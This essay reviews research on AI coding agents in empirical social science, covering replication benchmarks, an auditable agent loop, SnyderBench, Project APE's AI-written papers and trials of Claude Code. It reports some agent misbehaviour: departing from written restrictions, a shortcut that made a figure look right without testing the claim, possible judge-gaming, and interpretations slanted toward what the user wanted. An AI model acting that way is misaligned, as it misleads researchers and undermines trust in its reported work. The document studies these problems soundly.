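If the newspaper study has 48 defensible specifications and the political scientist reports the most negative estimate, *m* is 2 × 1/48, or about 4%. Unlike a *p*-value, the *m*-value measures how unusual the result is across different analyses of the same data.

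On the immigration question, 13.5% of the human teams' results had an *m*-value below 5%, compared with the roughly 5% expected if their analyses had been typical of those the agents generated. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but people may also have made good choices that agents seldom make. In the study of voting by mail, Straus counted every California county as having universal mail ballots from 2020. If a thousand agents had kept the old definition, his estimate might have looked extreme even though his definition was better.

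### Recording the search

Another answer to hidden searches is to record every specification an agent tries. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapts a method from AI research that needs only four files:

- **Instructions.** The researcher writes down the goal, the rules and a limit on the number of attempts.
- **An editable script.** This contains the analysis and is the only file the agent may change.
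- **A locked evaluator.** This program runs the script on fixed data and returns a score.
- **A log.** This records every attempt, including those that failed or crashed.

The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator, records the score, and keeps the change only if the score improves. When the search is over, the researcher tests the final script once on holdout data that the agent could not access.

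Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used this loop to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. A simple average of the forecasts is hard to beat. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, made 661 attempts to find a better method across three separate runs. The table shows how the typical forecast error compared with that of the simple average.

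| | Search data, to 2016 | Holdout data, 2017 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% smaller | 5.5% smaller |
| Run 2 | 49% smaller | 19% smaller |
| Run 3 | 19% smaller | 9% larger |

All three methods looked good on the data used to find them. In the later holdout period, which has only 36 quarters, one was worse than a simple average and the other two were not significantly better. The model's training data may also have included information about those years, which locking a file cannot prevent.

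The log also showed the agent moving away from its instructions. Shin had asked for a way to tune one method and told the agent not to combine it with others. The instructions also encouraged the agent to combine earlier near-misses if it got stuck, and by the end all three runs had gone beyond tuning. A program can detect a change to a locked file, but it can't easily tell whether an agent has followed a restriction written in ordinary language. A person reading the log can at least see when the agent departed from it.

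Forecasting suits this loop because a smaller error means a better forecast. The newspaper study has no such score, and a locked evaluator that rewarded larger or more significant effects would automate the search for a false result. The log would still let readers see all 48 specifications and where the reported one falls among them. The political scientist could also put her rule for the verdict in the locked program, to keep the agent from setting it aside when writing the conclusion, as Claude Code did under the confirmatory prompt.

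However, a log covers only one search. Shin reported all three searches, but a researcher could run the loop several times and publish only the log with the most convenient result.

### Proposing questions and designs

All of these experiments gave the models a research question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked models to come up with their own. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares the models' proposals with the work of Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who was Hall's doctoral adviser.

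Hall and Myers tested 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2. They showed each model summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then asked it to propose a study of American politics that paired an important causal question with a credible design. Each model did this 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals.

The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics. They saw a model's proposal beside a condensed version of one of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody already knew the answers, which study would teach us more about something important in American politics. A score of 50% on either judgement means graders preferred the model's proposal as often as Snyder's paper.

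GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Older models tended to compare states that adopted a policy with states that did not, although such states usually differ in other ways. From January 2026, almost all new models scored above 50% on design. They had begun to look for natural experiments instead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 93%, and Anthropic's newest models also beat Snyder's designs but by less, according to a Chinese news report on the results, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026).

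Scores for the importance of the questions improved much less. In the same report, no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model from any year scored above 50%. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored clearly above Snyder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 93% on design but scored lower on question importance than some less capable models.

### How much the judgements show

The comparison favours the models in some ways. They were asked for an important question and a credible design, which are almost exactly what the graders judged, while Snyder wrote his papers for journals. Some of his papers are also decades old, so the models could draw on what political scientists have since learned about design. Most importantly, Snyder carried out his studies, whereas a proposal can describe a perfect natural experiment without anyone checking that the data exist or that the rule worked as described. The 93% is therefore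 good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can write a convincing design, but weaker evidence that the design would work.

Telling graders to assume that the answers were unknown was fair to Snyder's older papers, but it also means that a model could do well with a question that somebody had already answered, which is easier to find than one that is both important and new.

The scores for questions have a further problem, which is that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Suppose that a model's question really is better in a share *w* of the comparisons, and that graders recognize the better question with probability *q*. Then

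expected score = *wq* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)

If graders are guessing, *q* is 0.5 and every model scores 50%, however good its questions are. If *q* is 0.6, scores can range only from 40% to 60%. Disagreement among graders could therefore keep a model from scoring high even if its questions were much better than Snyder's. But it can't explain scores well below 50%, and Hall and Myers report that graders often found the models' questions substantially less valuable. At least some graders must have shared a preference for Snyder's questions. The graders that were language models may have agreed with each other more than the human graders did.

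Fable 5.1's success could also be luck. If 19 models all proposed questions exactly as good as Snyder's, and each had a 2.5% chance of appearing clearly better, at least one would do so 38% of the time. That chance is lower if most of the models' questions are worse than Snyder's. Still, the newer Fable 5.2 did not stand out in the same way.

Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be objective, and that researchers may value a question partly because a person thought of it. The lack of agreement fits this idea, but it would also arise if PhD candidates had trouble judging importance from a short summary.

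Better procedures can produce more agreement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers compare proposals for research on AI safety, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Keeping only the judgements made with strong confidence left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the improvement in agreement probably comes from dropping the hard cases, so the 77% would not apply to proposals in general. But SnyderBench's graders might also agree more about questions if they could discuss them first.

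## Does success at replication carry over to whole studies?

If an agent can rebuild the newspaper study, it may seem a short step to letting it carry out the next study of that kind by itself. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Agents can match the results of published studies.
2. The studies in the tests resemble research in general.
3. Matching a published result takes the skills that new research needs.
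4. The steps missing from the tests will not spoil the study as a whole.

There is good evidence that agents can match published results. The best ones rerun most working replication packages correctly, and they still get the direction of most effects right when given only a description of the methods. Copying and recall inflate some scores, but tests for these problems suggest that most matches come from real analysis. The other three premises are harder to defend.

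### Which studies get into the tests

To score an agent against a published study, testers need data they can share and a result they trust. Each requirement rules out some published studies.

Studies that use tax records, hospital files or a company's internal data rarely qualify for replication benchmarks. Even in three political science journals, Xu and Yang could test only 251 of 384 papers, 237 of which reproduced fully. The success rate across all 384 could be anywhere from 62% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 133 would reproduce if someone supplied the missing materials. Restricted data are also a practical problem for new research, because an agency that lets researchers use tax records only on its own computers may not let them run a commercial language model there.

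Testers also prefer results that people have already verified. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes its scores as "conditional on complete and executable replication materials". Papers with such materials are unusually tidy. Schwartz and colleagues flagged discrepancies in 78% of economics articles or their appendices. Even if many of those flags are trivial or mistaken, a test limited to results that reproduce exactly leaves out a lot of ordinary research.

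Publication is also selective, so every paper in a benchmark reports a project that worked well enough to finish. Suppose the political scientist had first planned to measure each newspaper's decline from its subscription records, but dropped that plan when the publishers refused to share them. An agent that rebuilds her finished study would never have to recognize that the first plan was unworkable. Testers could add abandoned projects for which the right answer is that the available data can't settle the question. The ten "No Data" tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench have this kind of answer, but each covers a single result.

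### Replication as practice for research

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* calls reproduction a "minimal but necessary benchmark" for AI systems that are to take part in science. If so, an agent must pass it before running its own study, but passing doesn't show that the agent is ready. It is debatable whether an agent needs to be able to rerun old code at all. Codex failed most often on Stata packages, and an agent that writes a new study from scratch doesn't have to repair existing Stata code.

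The agents also had to infer each study's research question from its code and data, and both agents did well. But a finished analysis reveals much of its question. A script that regresses the change in turnout on a variable called "closed" leaves little to infer, whereas the political scientist had to choose that question from everything she could have asked about local news.

Falck and colleagues go further, suggesting that an agent may need the same skills to replicate a paper as to design its own experiments. They point out that many scientists start out by replicating existing results. They also argue that a paper leaves out much of the work behind it, so whoever replicates it has to guess at the missing details, try them out and revise. Kohler and colleagues found such gaps, tracing most of their agents' errors to methods that the papers did not fully describe.

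To develop these skills, Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday on machine-learning papers. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and gave the agent an hour and a share of one graphics processor to recreate it, often with a smaller version of the experiment. The team's model judge scored each attempt, and training made the behavior that led to high scores more likely. Faraday is a small model that gives instructions to a much larger one, GPT-5.5 in Codex, so it mainly learns how to direct the work, such as what to investigate and how far to scale down an experiment.

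| Test | Compared with | Faraday's result |
|---|---|---|
| 242 training tasks from machine-learning papers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Ahead on 73% |
| 68 tasks from papers on AI for science, outside its training | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Ahead on 60%; average score 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's |
| 41 cases in which the judge strongly favored Faraday | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Human experts preferred it to both in 29 |
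| 20 invented variants of existing tasks | GPT-5.5 | Ahead on 19 |

One of their examples is a study of whether a game-playing agent can reuse learned skills on new tasks. Faraday ran the stage in which the agent learns those skills. Claude's best attempt instead supplied a library that already contained the skills for the final tasks, so it could produce a figure that looked right without testing the claim. Such shortcuts would do even more harm in original research, where there is no published experiment to compare with the AI's.

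Only the 20 invented variants test whether Faraday's skills transfer beyond existing papers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two new tasks for each of ten papers, one testing the same claim on different data and one testing a different claim in the same setting. Faraday won nearly all of these tasks, which is encouraging, but Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated their judge on invented tasks. Faraday had also trained on that judge's scores, so it may have learned how to score well with the judge as well as how to do better science. It was also given the claim and the setting for every task, rather than choosing them itself.

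This is some evidence that skill at filling gaps carries over to unpublished experiments. It isn't evidence about choosing a question, and none of it comes from social science. In a stronger test, experts would compare original studies by two versions of the same agent, only one of which had been trained on replication.

Agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions about AI and had them work towards a paper. The agents did not substantively answer the questions, although reviewers considered a few of their minor findings relevant. They also committed to unpromising approaches too early. After seeing this in trial runs, the team had set a 48-hour exploration period before an agent could start writing, but a second agent could end the period early if it judged the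 exploration sufficient. Committing early does little harm in a replication, because the original researchers have already found an approach that works.

### Skills that come together in people

In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, Rainey (2026) argues that a good analysis has three features: the researcher made reasonable decisions, the code carries them out, and other people can easily check that it does. A match with −2.4 is good evidence that the agent's code carries out the political scientist's decisions. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could have made reasonable decisions itself, because she made most of them. Writing the code is still a large part of the work, and Rainey estimates that a typical political science project has 500 to 2,500 lines.

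A test of one skill can be a fair guide to a person's other skills, but it may be less reliable for agents. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, report that agents scored between 77% and 81% on the assessment their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. A person who scores 80% has probably taken statistics courses and read many papers, so the score also reflects some understanding of research. Agents learned to code in a different way, so the same score may not come with the same judgment. Singh and colleagues found that the agents' code was complex and the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear. In SnyderBench, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote excellent designs, but its questions were less valuable than those of some weaker models.

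How much does it matter if an agent is weaker at the untested steps? A study is sound only if every step is, so roughly

P(sound study) = P(good question and design) × P(correct data and estimates) × P(correct interpretation)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of a good question and design, a 95% chance of correct data and estimates, and a 70% chance of a correct interpretation. Its studies would be sound 47% of the time. If the 95% rose to 100%, they would be sound 49% of the time. Replication benchmarks mostly measure the data and estimates, so once scores are high, further gains in them make little difference to whole studies.

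Those percentages are invented, but some evidence suggests that interpretation is a weak point. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Pepinsky describes his first trials of Claude Code around the start of 2026. It wrote and ran analyses faster and better than he could, but in several cases it misread basic regression results in a provocative way, as if guessing what he wanted to hear. He estimated that he could turn a data set and a codebook into a draft article in ten minutes, but that the interpretation would probably be wrong even though the statistics would probably be right. These are one person's impressions of a model that newer ones have replaced, but they are consistent with the later experiment in which Claude Code's verdicts changed under a confirmatory prompt while its estimates barely moved.

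Agents can also extend a study when researchers have set its direction. For 923 of 4,452 articles, about one in five, Schwartz and colleagues' workflow developed an extension that was not in the original article but fitted its goals and assumptions. Those goals and assumptions came from the published article, so the extensions provide little evidence about whether the agent can set its own.

### A thousand papers written by AI

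The most direct way to find out whether agents can do whole studies is to let them try. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), based at the University of Zurich, aims to automate the whole research process, from the idea and the data to the finished paper. It generated 1,000 empirical economics papers between January and April 2026. Each estimates the effect of a policy, such as a tax, a subsidy or a law, on one or more outcomes.

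Checking 1,000 papers by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used AI checkers, whose accuracy then had to be tested. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) drew up CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors that a policy evaluation can contain. They then measured each checker's recall, which is the share of known errors that it finds. The first reasoning models had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best models found five in six errors, and in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

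The 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Even if recall stayed at 99%, a checker would find every error in a paper with ten independent errors only 90% of the time. At the February 2026 level of recall, it would find all ten 16% of the time. Recall also depends on the codebook, because a checker gets no credit for finding a kind of error that CRED doesn't list.

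A checker could achieve perfect recall by flagging every sentence, so its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, matters too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott asked an expert to judge whether reported errors were real, but only for Codex 5.5, an older checker that had the best recall when they selected it. There is therefore no precision figure for the checker with 99% recall. They also found that the checkers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

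*The Economist* reported the results for the 1,000 papers in November 2026, in an article that Cowen (2026) quotes at length in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. The checker found errors in every APE paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of these severe errors invalidated a paper's main result. At about the time the project was producing these papers, Claude Opus 4.6 could get 93% of the tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench right. If agents of similar ability wrote the APE papers, their skill at rerunning other people's analyses did not keep most of their own studies free of severe errors.

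### A hundred papers from top journals

To see how human economists compare, *The Economist* worked with Refine, a company that checks research. Refine randomly selected 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person checked them for serious errors. The review raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a serious error.

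*The Economist* warns that the two exercises behind the 84% and 10% figures are not directly comparable. The 100 journal papers had survived peer review, while the 1,000 APE papers had not been through similar selection. If a journal had accepted only the 158 APE papers without a severe error, the severe-error rate among accepted APE papers would have been zero. "Severe" and "grave" may also cover different errors.

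The human review of serious errors could also make a large difference. Suppose a checker raises 42 issues about a paper and wrongly grades one in 20 of them as severe. It would report at least one severe error in about 88% (1 − 0.95⁴²) of papers that have none. A human reviewer could remove most of these false alarms. Nobody has shown that APE's checker makes mistakes at that rate, and many of its flags are surely right.

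None of the APE papers was error-free, but the journal papers averaged 42 issues each, so few of them can have been error-free either. A fairer comparison would mix APE papers with economists' unpublished working papers and put them all through the same checker, then the same human review.

Errors may not be the main difference between AI and human papers. *The Economist* mentions another study that compared APE papers with published ones and found a bigger gap in their ideas than in their execution. It also reports that Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute had an AI referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones on qualities such as the novelty of the question. The AI papers scored higher in fields with a large existing literature, while the human papers scored equally well in all fields. Agents may therefore rely more on earlier work for their ideas than humans do. But 41 papers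 are too few to establish how human work varies between fields, and the AI referee may be biased.

### Unattended papers on electricity and public debt

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, has posted five papers that show in more detail what an agent does when it works alone. His system, Paperwright, starts from a typed request. Claude then chooses a question, reads the literature, gathers data, and writes and time-stamps an analysis plan before seeing any results. After Claude runs the analysis and drafts the paper, simulated referees review the draft, and the system checks every number and quotation against its source. Furman warns in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that nobody has verified or edited the papers and that they may contain mistakes.

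One paper examines whether electricity prices rise after a county gets its first data center. Claude used air-pollution permits to date the first data center in 182 US counties. Over the next six years, residential prices changed by −0.4 log points (roughly percent), with a standard error of 0.7. These figures alone imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to 1.0, but a more cautious calculation in the paper can't rule out changes between −5 and 4.5. For a household that pays $150 a month, the top of that wider range is an increase of about $7 a month.

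Furman says a request can be a single line, but this one was a long paragraph that gave the question, the source of the price data, the idea of dating openings from permits for backup generators, and the statistical methods. So Furman had already made many of the decisions that an agent in a replication test takes from the published paper. Claude still had to assemble the list of data centers and interpret an estimate near zero, although Furman had told it that a precise null result would count as a finding.

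Work on another of the papers, about who buys new US government debt, hit a kind of dead end that finished studies don't contain. Furman had asked for a test based on surprises in the Treasury's announcements of how much debt it would sell. The test didn't work, because the Treasury's advance guidance leaves almost no surprise for the market to react to. Claude reported this in full and drew its main findings from records of which kinds of investor had bought debt at auctions since 2000. Reporting that a planned test failed is good practice, and many researchers would be tempted to leave it out. An expert would have to judge whether the rest of the analysis is sound, and five papers are too few to estimate how often such runs succeed.

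### Four hundred social scientists with Claude Code

Most researchers who use agents don't hand over the whole study. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 7, 2026) reports a randomized trial with quantitative social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. The trial gave 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months and surveyed them and a control group over six months. According to MIT's recruitment notice, participants ranged from third-year doctoral students to full professors, and those without access received other compensation.

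Researchers with access made more use of AI, though not by a wide margin.

| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

After six months, the people given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. The 14% is an average over everyone who received access, including people who hardly used it, so the effect on regular users was probably larger.

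Anthropic sells Claude Code, donated the accounts and published the results, so it had an interest in finding large gains. That makes the lack of extra papers more believable. There is more reason to doubt the rise in projects, because the outcomes came from surveys and the participants knew whether they had received the tool. Starting a project is also a modest achievement, and if an agent makes it easy to try out an idea, researchers may start more projects and later drop more of them.

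The six-month trial was also short. Suppose the newspaper study takes 12 months, five of them for cleaning and analyzing data. An agent that did this part five times as fast would cut the total to eight months, and even one that did it instantly would leave seven months of other work. Either way, a study the political scientist began at the start of the trial would still be unfinished at the end. An agent could have helped researchers finish projects already under way, but apparently not enough to produce a detectable rise in papers. Some people in the control group probably adopted coding agents too, which would make any effect harder to see. Regular use among the social scientists surveyed rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

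Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports the first survey of 1,260 researchers, conducted in February and March. Those who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they were no more likely to have submitted papers to journals. The trial found no such increase in working papers. Much of the 75% difference may therefore reflect the kind of researcher who adopts new tools early, although these users may also have had more time to learn the tools.

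A larger number of projects without a larger number of papers could also mean that other work is now slowing researchers down. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers of how scientists use ChatGPT, points out that speeding up some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks stay slow. There is evidence of this in software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but that the gains did not fully reach the firms' output. Colleagues took longer to review each change, made more comments and sent more changes back for revision. A social scientist with a fast agent may likewise spend the time saved on checking its work.

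The trial tested agents as assistants to people, who chose the questions and decided when a paper was ready. The lack of extra papers therefore doesn't show that agents can't write papers alone, and Project APE produced 1,000 in four months. A large increase wouldn't have shown that agents can do good research alone either, because people would still have guided and corrected them.

Assistance and automation can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an agent and then recommended whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, the agent favored one of two defensible options, which was picked by coin flip without the specialists' knowledge. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would be chance. When they explained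 their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The researchers in Anthropic's trial may likewise have left more of the analysis to Claude Code than they realized, and may have missed some of its mistakes. Teams using ChatGPT in Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' trial also missed mistakes, finding fewer major errors than teams working without AI.
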